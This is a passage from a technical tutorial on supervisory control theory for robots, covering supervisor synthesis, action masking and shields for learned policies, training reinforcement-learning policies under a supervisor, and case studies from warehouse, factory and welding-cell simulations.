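If robot 2 cannot be held at its starting point, perhaps because a person sends it off by hand, its entry into B is uncontrollable. The robots could then collide if robot 1 were already in B, or reach the deadlock if it were in A. The algorithm also deletes the states in which robot 1 is in A or B before robot 2 sets off, so robot 1 always has to wait for robot 2 to finish.

Step 3 depends on the marking. If the designer had marked every state, every state would count as a completed task, and the algorithm would not remove the deadlock. Eclipse's *Data-based supervisory controller synthesis*, a documentation page for the open-source tool CIF, warns that synthesis does not prevent deadlock in marked states. Such a deadlock is harmless when both robots have finished their tasks. Even with correct marking, the algorithm guarantees only that the robots can finish, and whether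 they do depends on the policy.

### A deadline that a fault makes unenforceable

In Raman and colleagues' buffer example, robot 1 brings items to a one-item buffer that robot 2 empties, and robot 2 can break down. Robot 1 may deliver only to an empty buffer, robot 2 may pick up only from a full one, and each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up.

These rules fail the controllability test because they allow robot 1 to pick up an item while the buffer is full. If robot 2 then breaks down, robot 1 may miss its deadline, and the supervisor can neither prevent the breakdown nor force the repair. According to Raman and colleagues, the nearest enforceable rule lets robot 1 pick up an item only if the buffer is empty.

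They give this result without a formal analysis, but working backward from the violation state produces it if the model counts the five steps with a clock. In the violation state, robot 1 is carrying an item, the buffer is full and no steps are left. The supervisor cannot stop the clock, so while robot 2 is down, the state with one step left leads to the violation, as does every earlier state back to the pick-up. If robot 2 is still working, a fault leads to one of these states. The algorithm therefore deletes every state in which robot 1 is carrying an item and the buffer is full. The supervisor can keep the system out of these states by disabling the pick-up when the buffer is full. A pick-up with an empty buffer remains safe if the buffer is no more than five steps away, because only robot 1 can fill it.

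Robot 2 has the same deadline, however, and Raman and colleagues do not say what happens if it breaks down while carrying an item. If the model allows this, the computation deletes, for the same reason, every state in which robot 2 is carrying an item. The supervisor would then never let robot 2 empty the buffer, and production would stop after the first item. The designer could fix this before training by suspending robot 2's deadline during a breakdown, which may be what Raman and colleagues intended.

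### When nothing is left

If the marked states in the buffer example required a processed item, the algorithm would go on to delete every state, including the initial one. The same happens at the crossing if "start" is uncontrollable, because the backward steps continue past (Approaching, Approaching) until all nine states are deleted. K↑ is then empty. According to the *Resulting supervisor* page of Eclipse's CIF documentation, the tool reports an empty supervisor error in this case and creates no output file.

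An empty result proves that no supervisor can meet the requirements for this plant, with this division into controllable and uncontrollable events. More training would not help, because a policy cannot prevent uncontrollable events either. Better brakes or an earlier stop line can make an event controllable. It may also be that a requirement is stricter than necessary, the plant model contains an event that cannot really happen, or the designer marked the wrong states. The result does not show which of these is the cause, so it makes sense to add the requirements one at a time and see which one makes the supervisor empty.

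A nonempty result can also be useless. If the requirements leave no alternative, the algorithm returns a supervisor that keeps both robots Away forever, which counts as nonblocking because (Away, Away) is marked. CIF prints a warning for each controllable event that the supervisor never enables. It may also add a condition that limits the system's starting states. If the crossing model allowed the robots to start anywhere, this condition would exclude the four deleted states, and the operators would have to check the robots' positions before starting the supervisor.

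### What synthesis costs

If the plant has m states and the specification has n, their product has at most mn states. Ramadge and Wonham bound the time for computing K↑ by a constant times m²n². This is manageable for a small plant, but m grows exponentially with the number of robots. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have 5¹⁰ states, or about 10 million, so m² is about 95 trillion. Most computations need far less time than the bound allows, but even storing the transitions one by one soon becomes impractical.

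Ramadge and Wonham describe the case in which several robots share no events and at most k of them may be in certain states at once, as at a crossing. If the supervisor only has to coordinate the robots, without taking away anything that each could do on its own, a program can find the maximally permissive supervisor without building the product, in time polynomial in the number of robots and the number of states per robot. If the robots share even one event, such as a parcel handover, no polynomial-time method exists in general, although suitable restrictions on the shared events can make one possible.

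Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, shows that when the supervisor observes every event, dynamic programming easily finds a correct one, but finding one with as few states as possible is intractable. The two-state supervisor for the crossing was easy to find by hand, but for a large plant an engineer will usually have to accept a supervisor with more states than necessary.

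### Tools

The current tools CIF and Supremica accept automata with variables and store sets of states as binary decision diagrams rather than listing each state (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025, *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0*). A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state, with identical parts merged, so a small diagram can represent millions of states. Three older tools, DESTool, DESUMA and TCT, work with ordinary automata and do not use these diagrams. CIF grew out of research at Eindhoven University of Technology and collaborations with the Dutch infrastructure authority, the chip-machine maker ASML and Philips.

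CIF's output suits a learned policy well. The supervisor has one condition on the current state for each controllable event, and it enables the event when the condition is true. For "start₁" at the crossing, the condition would be that robot 2 is Away. A program can evaluate all the conditions before each decision and give the policy the list of enabled events. By default, CIF writes the conditions as ordinary logical formulas. People can read these for small systems, but the formulas often grow exponentially for larger ones. CIF can also output the decision diagrams themselves, which stay much smaller but are practically impossible for people to understand. An engineer may therefore be unable to read the supervisor for a large fleet, as with a neural network, but the supervisor, unlike the network, comes with a proof.

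Hendriks and colleagues tested CIF on 23 industrial and academic models and describe improvements made between the versions of December 2022 and June 2024. They conclude that complex models still need faster synthesis, even when the engineer uses several smaller supervisors instead of one. They also note that synthesis cannot verify that the plant and requirements match what the engineer intended, which is why the toolkit includes a simulator.

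Open-source tools such as Nadzoru convert the computed automaton into a program that runs on the robot. Lopes and colleagues adapted such a tool to generate the control software for their swarms automatically. This removes the risk that a programmer makes a mistake when translating a correct supervisor into code.

### Using learning to guide the search

Another way to reduce computation is to build only part of the product. On-the-fly directed controller synthesis starts at the initial state and adds one transition at a time. As it goes, it classifies states as winning or losing, depending on whether a controller can still succeed from them, and it stops as soon as it finds a controller that meets the requirements. Its running time depends mostly on the order in which it explores transitions.

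Reinforcement learning can make that choice. The search program receives a reward of −1 for each transition it adds, so it learns to finish with as few as possible. It trains on small problems, then works on larger ones of the same kind. Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, found that search policies trained this way are unreliable outside a narrow range. Their test problem was to synthesize an air traffic controller that prevents collisions between landing aircraft. They trained 60 policies on problems with two or three aircraft and one to three altitude levels, then tried them on all 225 combinations of up to fifteen aircraft and fifteen levels, with a limit of 10,000 transitions per problem. Individual policies did well mainly on problems whose proportions resembled those of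 their training problem.

Ubukata and colleagues combined up to six policies, giving more weight to those that had done well on similar problems and had higher confidence in their first choice. The combined policies solved more problems than any single policy, and most of the improvement came from the first two or three policies. All the results come from one test problem, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a warehouse.

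The learning in this method cannot make the controller unsafe, because the synthesis algorithm decides which states are winning by the same rules whatever the order of the search. A bad search policy wastes time or reaches the limit without an answer. The method can also produce a less permissive controller. It saves synthesis time by stopping at the first controller that works, but that controller may disable events that the maximally permissive supervisor would leave enabled, which could slow every delivery.

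## Connecting the supervisor to the policy

Synthesis produces one condition on the current state for each controllable event. These conditions protect the robots only if a program evaluates them before every decision and never sends a command they rule out.

### The runtime loop

The program that connects the supervisor to the policy repeats five steps:

1. Receive an event, for example a report that robot 1 has left the crossing.
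2. Move the supervisor to its next state.
3. Evaluate the condition for each controllable event and list the enabled events. This list is the action mask.
4. Pass the mask to the policy, which picks an event from it or waits.
5. If another event has arrived in the meantime, discard the choice and go back to step 2. Otherwise, send the command and treat it as the next event.

At the crossing with the two fast robots, the first mask contains "start₁" and "start₂". If the policy picks "start₁", the supervisor moves from "both Away" to "one robot out". The next mask is empty, so the policy can only wait. After robot 1 reports "enter₁" and "leave₁", the mask contains both "start" events again.

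Step 2 takes a single table lookup, however long the robots have been running. A supervisor is defined as a function of the whole event history, but *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) proves that the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor needs only the current state once the engineer has merged the specification into the plant.

Step 5 is needed because a mask can become outdated. Suppose pedestrians also use the crossing, and the slower delivery robots, which can stop at the line, must not enter while someone is crossing. The policy picks "enter₁" while the crossing is empty, but a pedestrian steps onto it before the program sends the command. The current mask no longer allows that command. The basic theory ignores such delays because, as *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) explains, it assumes that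 the supervisor reacts fast enough to signals from the machine. This assumption is harder to meet with a large neural network, because events can arrive while the network is still computing its choice.

### Masking before the choice or correcting after it

Most learned policies give each action a probability. To apply a mask, the program sets the probabilities of disabled actions to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

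π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s),

where the sum runs over the enabled actions b. With a neural network, programmers usually get the same result by setting the scores of disabled actions to minus infinity before the last layer turns scores into probabilities.

The other method is to let the policy choose freely and replace the action if the supervisor has disabled it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe both methods for a shield, a runtime component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. When their shield corrects a choice, it substitutes an arbitrary but fixed safe action. This table compares the two methods for a robot at a junction where the supervisor has disabled "left" and the substitute is "wait":

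| Action | Policy alone | Masked | Corrected to "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| straight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| wait | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Both versions are safe, but the corrected robot spends most of its decisions waiting. As a less crude correction, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank its actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one. If the policy samples its actions, the program can also keep sampling until it gets an enabled action. This gives exactly the masked probabilities and takes an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 draws in this example.

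Correction can be used with a finished policy whose internals nobody can change, such as a controller bought from a supplier, and the policy doesn't need to receive the mask. Masking needs access to the policy's action probabilities, but it leaves the choice among the safe actions to the policy, which has been trained to make it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) prefers blocking to overwriting for this reason. Masking therefore seems the better default for a team that trains its own policy, although the two methods also affect training differently.

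Strictly speaking, correction goes beyond what a supervisor does, because a supervisor never chooses an event. The rule that picks the substitute is a small second policy, so it too must choose an event that the mask allows.

### Why any policy stays within the supervised behaviour

If the program follows the loop, every run of the model belongs to the closed loop, whatever the policy does. The proof is by induction on the number of events in the run.

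A run with no events is the empty string, which belongs to the closed loop by definition. Suppose a run s with n events belongs to the closed loop, and let σ be the next event.

- If σ is uncontrollable, the supervisor enables it after s, because a supervisor always enables every uncontrollable event. The plant can produce σ after s, since it has just done so. Therefore sσ belongs to the closed loop.
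- If σ is controllable, it occurred because the program sent the command. The program sends only commands from the mask for s, so the supervisor enables σ after s. The plant can produce it, and sσ again belongs to the closed loop.

Every run with n + 1 events therefore belongs to the closed loop, which completes the induction. Synthesis ensures that no string in the closed loop leads to a forbidden state.

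The proof assumes only that the policy chooses from the mask. The policy can choose at random, it can have trained for only a minute, and its weights can change between decisions. Even an attacker who took over the neural network could not cause a collision in the model without also changing the program around the network. The theory has had this generality from the start. Ehlers and colleagues point out that supervisory control does not model how the plant chooses among the enabled events, so its results hold for every way of choosing, including a learned one.

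The reward does not appear in the proof, so an engineer can change it without proving safety again. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) also separates the agent's permitted behaviour from the convergence of its learning, but leaves uncontrollable events to future work. Without uncontrollable events, the induction requires only its second case.

The proof depends on the model. It concludes that the plant can produce σ because the plant has just done so, but the plant is an automaton that models the robots, and the robots produce the actual events. The step is valid only if the robots never do anything that the automaton rules out. The supervisor must also receive every event in the right order, or it will compute the mask for a different run. Finally, a controllable event must not happen without a command. If a robot's brake slips and the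 robot rolls out of Away, "start" occurs even if the supervisor has disabled it.

The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues has a similar condition. Their shield uses a simplified model of the environment, and a safety violation can occur only after the environment does something the model excludes. The program can detect some of these departures from the model. For example, if robot 2 reports "enter₂" while the supervisor has it in Away, the guarantee no longer holds, and the program should raise an alarm.

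### Safe policies that get nothing done

A policy that never starts either robot satisfies the theorem. So does a policy that always sends robot 1 when both robots are Away, which leaves robot 2 waiting forever with its parcel. The nonblocking property doesn't rule out either policy, because the only marked state is (Away, Away). The idle policy never leaves that state, and the unfair policy returns to it after every round.

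Marking only the states in which both robots have made a delivery would not solve the problem. Ehlers and colleagues write the nonblocking property as the temporal formula AG EF *acc*, which means that from every reachable state (AG), some path leads (EF) to a marked state (*acc*). Ensuring that the robots reach a marked state would require AG AF *acc*, which means that every path leads to one.

If the specification includes "robot 2 must eventually go", there is no maximally permissive supervisor. One supervisor could let robot 1 go up to ten times before robot 2's turn, another up to eleven, and so on. Each is more permissive than the last, but a supervisor with no limit would allow robot 2 to wait forever. Ehlers and colleagues show this with a small system that can move back and forth between two states before it goes on to its goal.

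A fixed limit avoids this difficulty. For example, the specification could allow robot 1 to start at most three times in a row while robot 2 has a parcel. A finite automaton can count to three, so ordinary synthesis can handle this rule. After the third start, the supervisor disables "start₁" until robot 2 has gone. Robot 1 can then no longer starve robot 2, but the policy can still leave both robots standing still.

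The runtime program could end this inaction by picking an enabled event itself whenever the policy has waited for thirty seconds without a good reason. The safety proof also covers this rule, because the program picks only events that the mask allows.

Randomness also helps in principle. Suppose that in every state, each event possible in the closed loop has probability at least p of coming next, and a marked state is at most n events away. From any state, the robots then reach a marked state within n events with probability at least pⁿ, so they eventually reach one with probability 1, after at most n/pⁿ events on average. But with p = 0.1 and n = 10, this bound is 100 billion events, so meeting it is little evidence that a policy is useful. A trained policy that never picks "start₂" does not meet the condition on p.

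### When two robots act in the same time step

The induction adds one event at a time, but multi-robot learning programs often have every robot choose an action at each time step. Suppose both robots are Away and each has its own policy. The supervisor permits "start₁" and "start₂" individually, so each policy's mask allows it to start, and both do. The plant is now in (Approaching, Approaching), a state that synthesis deleted because no command can prevent a collision from there.

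If each policy starts with probability 0.5, this happens in a quarter of the time steps in which both robots are Away. One robot may clear the crossing before the other arrives, so the robots will not always collide, and a short test could miss the error.

The controllable case of the induction fails here because "start₂" was no longer in the mask when robot 2 started. It was in the mask for s, but by then the run was s followed by "start₁", and the mask for that longer run is empty.

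The problem comes from combining two models of time. Ehlers and colleagues contrast supervisory control with reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that computes controllers from temporal formulas. In reactive synthesis, every signal has a value in every time step, which suits a chip with a global clock. In supervisory control, events occur one after another. If a program applies a mask made for single events to a whole time step, neither theory's guarantee holds.

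The simplest remedy is to process the events one at a time. The program takes robot 1's choice, updates the supervisor and computes a new mask before taking robot 2's choice. At the crossing, the new mask disables "start₂" if robot 1 has just started. The existing proof applies without changes. If the program always takes robot 1's choice first, robot 2 may wait indefinitely, so the program should rotate the order.

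Even if the program approves moves one at a time, it has to wait for a robot to report leaving a cell before it lets another robot enter. Suppose robot 1 is about to leave cell B and robot 2 is about to enter it. The program approves robot 1's move, updates the supervisor as if B were now empty, and approves robot 2's move. If it sends both commands at once and robot 2 is faster, both robots will be in B for a moment.

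Another remedy is to mask joint actions, which combine one action from each robot. When both robots are Away, each can start or wait, so there are four joint actions, and the mask removes the one in which both start. In general, the program can permit a joint action only if its events are safe in every possible order. Each command must still be enabled when its turn comes, even if uncontrollable events occur in between.

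Joint masking lets robots move together wherever this is safe, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. A central program also has to draw the joint action, because the robots can no longer choose independently. If each of the two robots at the crossing started with probability 0.5 before masking, the three remaining combinations now have a probability of one third each. Independent policies cannot produce these probabilities, because if each robot sometimes starts, both will sometimes start at once.

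The program can also give one robot at a time permission to choose an action while the others wait. Each robot then keeps its own policy and needs only a mask for its own actions. This is the easiest method to add to robots with separately trained policies, but it wastes time when the robots are far apart and could safely move at the same time. If the robot with permission never uses it, the others are stuck, so the permission has to expire. The robot must enforce the expiry itself, because a message withdrawing the permission could get lost.

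For two robots, joint masking adds little overhead and gives the most freedom. With more robots and a central controller, serialising is the safer starting point because the engineer doesn't have to analyse every possible order of events.

### When the supervisor disables everything the policy prefers

Sometimes the mask leaves only actions that the policy almost never takes. If their original probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.00001, renormalising turns them into about 0.91 and 0.09. The choice is safe, but it depends on a tiny difference in the network's output that training may hardly have influenced. These decisions are worth logging, because a large number of them suggests that training has not prepared the policy for the supervisor.

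The mask can also be empty, as it is at the crossing whenever one robot is out. The renormalisation formula then divides by zero. Ignoring empty masks would avoid the error, but it would let the policy choose an action when the supervisor permits none.

The usual solution is to add a waiting action that is always available. Waiting is safe at the crossing because a robot in Away stands still and the model already includes everything the other robot can do in the meantime. But waiting isn't safe everywhere. A robot on a slope may roll, a hovering drone uses up its battery, and a moving robot needs room to stop.

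Waiting therefore has to be part of the model. In an automaton without a clock, waiting means the program sends no command while uncontrollable events continue. Synthesis accounts for these events if the engineer has included them all, such as "battery empty" for the drone. In a model with a clock, waiting also lets time pass. In the buffer example of Raman and colleagues, a robot still carrying its item one step before the deadline will miss it by waiting.

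Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which doing nothing is dangerous. A water tank holds 100 litres and loses up to 1 litre per second. Opening a valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and each valve setting must last for at least three seconds. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield forces the valve open.

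An ordinary supervisor could not force the valve open. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extend the theory so that a supervisor can force certain events, which then happen before any uncontrollable event can. They prove that a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor also exists in this setting. Suppose the supervisor could force an approaching robot to turn into a side lane before it reached the crossing. It could then let both robots approach and force one aside when the other entered. The hardware would have to guarantee that the turn always happens in time.

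A robot may also need to be able to wait because its safety layer is still computing. Könighofer and colleagues compute their shield while the system is running, analysing a robot's options at the end of a corridor while it drives there. They cannot guarantee that the analysis will finish in time, so they restrict the method to settings in which the robot can do something else, such as wait.

### Supervisors and shields

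Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by combining a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment into a game. In each round, the environment chooses what the controller observes, and then the controller chooses an action. The algorithm finds the winning states, from which the controller can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to winning states. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

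This is close to the backward deletion that produces a supervisor, with the environment's choices taking the place of uncontrollable events. The shield also has a property like maximal permissiveness, which Alshiekh and colleagues call minimal interference: it forbids an action only if, in the model, the action could lead to a violation that nothing could prevent afterwards. Both guarantees hold however the policy learns. If the crossing program sends one command at a time and can always wait, a shield and a supervisor would impose the same restriction.

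A nonblocking supervisor prevents deadlocks that a shield can allow. In the example with cells A and B, a shield that only enforces "never two robots in one cell" lets the robots get stuck, because they can wait forever without breaking the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield never deadlocks in the sense that it always offers at least one action, but that action can be to wait.

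Ehlers and colleagues show that game methods can nevertheless handle the nonblocking property. They replace each plant state with one state where the controller moves and several where the environment moves, one for each controllable event and one for "no command". A plant with nine states and two controllable events, like the crossing, becomes a graph with 9 × (2 + 2) = 36 states. They prove that the maximally permissive strategy for AG EF *acc* on this graph corresponds to the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor. The translation takes polynomial time, so the choice between the two frameworks need not depend on whether the task requires nonblocking.

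The type of shield matters more. The shield of Könighofer and colleagues uses probabilities and looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. It blocks an action if its risk of a violation within those steps is too far above the lowest risk available. The least risky action therefore always stays enabled, which leaves the policy at least one action even when every action is dangerous. The robot may also reach a state from which a violation is likely after the last step analysed. The induction proof does not carry over to such a shield, because an action in its mask can lead to a forbidden state.

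A supervisor is the more natural choice for robots that report events at irregular times and must be able to finish their tasks. A shield fits better when all robots act on a common clock and something has to happen at every step, as with the valve. The shield's actions must then be joint actions of the robots, or it will permit the same double start at the crossing.

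## Training the policy under the supervisor

A supervisor keeps the model out of the forbidden states whatever the policy does, so poor training cannot make a supervised robot unsafe in the model. But training determines how much reward the robot earns, and a learning program has to try many bad actions before it finds good ones. The engineer has to decide whether to use the supervisor during training.

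### Three ways to train

The engineer can train the policy without the action mask and add the mask afterwards, or apply it from the first training step. The engineer can also leave out the mask entirely and subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation.

| Procedure | Safe in the model during training? | Safe in the model afterwards? | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train freely, then mask | no | yes | to act without a supervisor |
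| Train with the mask on | yes | yes, while the mask stays on | to act under the supervisor |
| Penalise violations, no mask | no | no | to weigh violations against gains |

The safety proof still holds when the policy trains with the mask on, because the proof allows the policy to change between decisions. It also allows random exploration, as long as the mask permits the random actions. Without the mask, the robot will break the rules many times during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on real robots.

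It is a mistake to train the policy with the mask on and then remove it, because the policy has never tried the disabled actions and so has learned nothing about them. If the program stores its value estimates in a table that starts at zero, the disabled actions still have the value zero. When the robot loses points at every step, zero is the highest value in the table, so the unmasked robot would pick exactly the actions that the supervisor used to disable.

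Adding the mask only after training keeps the robot safe but can make it useless. Suppose a robot at a junction earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel. The way straight ahead takes 6 steps and a detour takes 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31 by the short way and 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30 by the detour. People work in the aisle straight ahead, so the supervisor never lets the robot enter it. This table gives the value of each action at the junction:

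| Action | Trained freely | Trained with the mask on |
|---|---|---|
| straight | 5.31 | disabled |
| wait | 4.78 | 3.87 |
| detour | 4.30 | 4.30 |

In free training, waiting has a value of 4.78 because it only postpones the short way by one step. When the engineer adds the mask, "straight" is no longer available, so the policy picks the action with the next highest value, which is to wait. One step later the robot is in the same situation and waits again, so it never delivers the parcel and earns nothing. The policy trained with the mask on takes the detour and earns 4.30.

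A policy that samples its actions from their probabilities would eventually leave the junction, but it could waste a lot of time there. It is better to continue training with the mask on, although whether this works depends on a detail of the learning rule.

### Supervised Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of values. The value Q(x, a) estimates the discounted reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards. When an action has produced a reward r and a new state x′, the program updates the table:

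Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. The program usually explores by picking a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest value otherwise. Under a supervisor, both choices must be limited to the actions the mask allows. The maximum in the update must also run only over the actions a′ that the supervisor enables in x′.

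Suppose training continues at the junction with the mask on and α at 0.1. Each time the robot waits, the update lowers the value of waiting by 1%. After eleven waits, the value has fallen from 4.78 to 4.28, which is less than the 4.30 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. But if the maximum also included "straight", the new estimate for waiting would be 0.9 × 5.31 = 4.78, which is the value it already has, so the robot would keep waiting however long training continued.

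The state x has to include the supervisor's state as well as the robot's. In the grid example of Raman and colleagues, a robot must not make two left turns in a row. It can reach the same square and heading by driving forward or by turning left, but it may turn left next only if it drove forward. A single value for that square and heading would mix the two situations.

Raman and colleagues therefore keep a separate value table for each combination of states of three automata. Two track the safe and unsafe action sequences. The third, a reward machine, sets the reward according to how far the task has progressed. If the three automata had 4, 7 and 6 states, the program would need 4 × 7 × 6 = 168 tables, each with an entry for every robot state and action. Every extra rule can multiply this number, and the program has to learn each table from experience.

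The set of enabled actions depends only on the current combined state, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions in some states. Q-learning therefore converges to the best policy that the supervisor allows, provided, as usual, that it keeps trying every enabled action in every state and that the learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

### Two omissions in the published algorithm

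The pseudocode of Raman and colleagues restricts the robot to actions that do not lead to a violation, but its update rule takes the maximum over all next actions a′. Only the text below the algorithm says that a′ must also not lead to the violation state, so a programmer who copies the pseudocode alone will implement a different method.

The difference matters in the paper's example, where each step before the finish has a reward between −1 and −20. If the tables start at zero, a disabled action keeps the value zero because the robot never takes it, while the values of the enabled actions become negative. Suppose a left turn has a reward of −10, and the best enabled action after it is worth −40. With γ at 0.9, the correct estimate for the turn is −10 + 0.9 × (−40) = −46. But a second left turn is now disabled and still has the value zero, so the printed rule gives −10. Every turn disables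 another turn in the same direction, so the program would greatly overvalue turning. The mistake would be harmless if all rewards were positive, because the enabled actions would then have values above zero.

The printed rule for the end of an episode also omits a term. It adds αr to the old value without subtracting α times the old value, so the value keeps growing with each visit instead of settling at r. Neither omission affects safety, because the mask still applies whenever the robot picks an action. The experiment's good results suggest that the program itself was correct.

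Neto (2010) had already published an update rule with the correct maximum. The rule works in continuous time and multiplies a reward by e^(−βτ) after an action that lasts τ time units, so a reward counts for less after a slow action than after a fast one. Commands to start or stop an action take no time, so they add no discount. A robot that could start and stop forever without letting time pass might collect unlimited reward, so Neto assumes that no such loop exists. In his experiment, a supervisor enforces this by making the robot wait between starting and stopping. His convergence proof covers runs in which commands alternate with events that take time, and he leaves the general case to future work.

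### The grid experiment

In Raman and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot collects three items in order and brings them back to its starting point. The supervisor prevents U-turns and enforces the recovery sequence if the robot drops an item. The program trained for 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps each, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The exploration probability ε started at 0.25 and fell by 5% every 10,000 episodes, ending at about 0.019.

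At the end of training, the robot completed the task in about 95% of episodes. Random exploration probably caused most of the failures, since with ε at 0.019 a 60-step episode contains about one random action on average. When Raman and colleagues switched exploration off, the robot completed the task optimally every time.

The supervisor did not control the order in which the robot first picked up the items. Instead, the reward machine deducted 10 points per step at the beginning, 8 after the first item, 6 after the second and 1 after the third. Once the robot had picked up an item in the wrong order, it lost 20 points for every further step. The robot could therefore break the ordering rule during training, whereas the mask provably prevented it from making U-turns.

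The experiment did not include an unsupervised robot for comparison, so the results do not show whether the mask sped up learning or how much it reduced the reward. It also used only one robot and had no synthesis step.

### How a supervisor can speed up learning

Neto's thesis compares different amounts of supervision using a simulated robot that drives through the corridors of a building, meets people and leads them to one of two rooms. The robot earns 100 points for bringing a person to the right room. It loses 50 points if it abandons a person, 50 if the person gets tired of waiting and 10 if it bumps into a wall.

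Neto wrote two supervisors for this robot. The navigation supervisor contains a map and disables movements towards walls. The interaction supervisor makes the robot get a person's attention, ask where the person wants to go and then drive there. He tested the robot with neither, with each one separately and with both. All four schemes also included the supervisor that makes the robot wait between starting and stopping an action. Each test lasted 50,000 time units, with α at 0.2 and ε at 0.1:

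| Supervisors | Interactions | Led to the room | Person gave up | Robot gave up | Help declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,353 | 34.8% | 26.1% | 14.7% | 28.1% |
| Navigation | 2,473 | 36.8% | 24.9% | 14.0% | 24.3% |
| Interaction | 2,362 | 57.7% | 7.8% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Both | 2,655 | 60.6% | 6.1% | 0% | 33.2% |

The percentages in the first row add up to 103.7%, so at least one of them is wrong. The difference between the schemes is too large for this error to change the overall result. With both supervisors, the robot led about 1,610 people to their rooms, compared with about 820 without them.

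Most of the improvement came from the interaction supervisor, which is close to a complete plan for dealing with people. Without it, the robot had to learn the right order of actions by trial and error and wait for another person after each mistake. The supervisor also prevented the robot from giving up on anyone. More people declined help, presumably because the robot reached the point of asking more people.

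According to Neto, all four schemes eventually approached a similar rate of reward, and exploration accounted for the remaining differences. The supervisors mainly saved the robot from having to learn what the designer already knew. They also removed few chances to earn reward, since driving into a wall or leaving a person halfway never increases it. A safety rule that forbids a shortcut with a higher reward would reduce what the robot could earn.

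### Leaving some decisions to learning

A supervisor can also enforce the fixed rules of a factory while a learned policy makes the commercial decisions. Zielinski (2021) did this for a simulated car plant with six machines and four buffers. Some cars get extra equipment and others go straight to final assembly. A car that fails the quality test can leave the line or go back for rework.

The supervisor keeps the buffers from overflowing or running empty and tracks each car's type. The plant automaton has 540 states and the specification has 81. Their product has 18,630 states, which synthesis reduced to a supervisor with 1,309 states and 4,878 transitions. Zielinski left two decisions out of the specification: whether to add extra equipment and whether to rework a rejected car. A fixed limit on rework would have required the automaton to count the attempts for each car, and the best limit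 changes with costs and prices.

He then turned the supervisor into the training environment. Its states became the states of a Markov decision process, and its events became the actions. He added rewards and the probabilities of passing the quality test. The environment excludes the events that the supervisor disables, so the learning program cannot try them.

The program learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates a value using the next action chosen instead of the best one. The supervisor always allows that action, so the update never uses the value of a forbidden action, as Q-learning's maximum can. Zielinski also tried a version that adds up the rewards from several steps before using a value from the table.

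At each training step, the program puts the policy's command in a list with the uncontrollable events that could happen and draws one at random. If the list has three uncontrollable events, the policy's command is drawn a quarter of the time. In a real plant, the speeds of the machines would determine which event comes first. Wrong odds can lead the policy to learn the wrong strategy, but they do not make the plant unsafe.

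Zielinski varied the probability that a car with extra equipment would pass the test from 90% down to 10%, and also tested 100 scenarios with random costs and probabilities. He reports that performance improved ninefold over decisions made without learning. Performance here is a score that combines profits and costs chosen for the example, not the number of cars built, and a ratio of such scores can become very large when the baseline is close to zero.

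### A welding cell with four robots

*Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production* (Wete, Greenyer and colleagues, 2024) applies learning to several robots that share a workspace. Four simulated robots make twelve spot welds on the underbody of a car. Each robot can reach seven or eight of the welding points, so the program must assign the welds to robots and order them. Some welds must come before others, and a robot can break down and need to return home for repair.

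Each action assigns a task to every robot at once, so the controller must check combinations of tasks. For example, one robot cannot work at point 11 while another works at point 0, because they might collide. Wete and colleagues find such conflicts before training by simulating every pair of movements by two different robots. During training and operation, the controller limits the policy to assignments that satisfy the collision rules and the required order of welds.

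The policy used Q-learning with a table. Its reward was the negative of the time that had passed, and the table began with estimates of the cycle time, which is the time needed to finish one car. Wete and colleagues compared it with random choices and with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations before it chooses. All three used the same controller. The table gives the average cycle time over 2,000 cars:

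| Interruption probability | Random | Tree search | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.04 s | 18.87 s | 18.80 s |
| 0.0125 | 29.29 s | 28.58 s | 28.26 s |

Q-learning was faster than random choices by 1.3% without interruptions and 3.5% with them, saving about 8 and 35 minutes over 2,000 cars. With interruptions, the slowest cycle was slightly longer under Q-learning (92.5 seconds) than under random choices (88.5 seconds). Once the controller had removed all unsuitable assignments, even a random policy worked fairly well, so learning had little left to improve.

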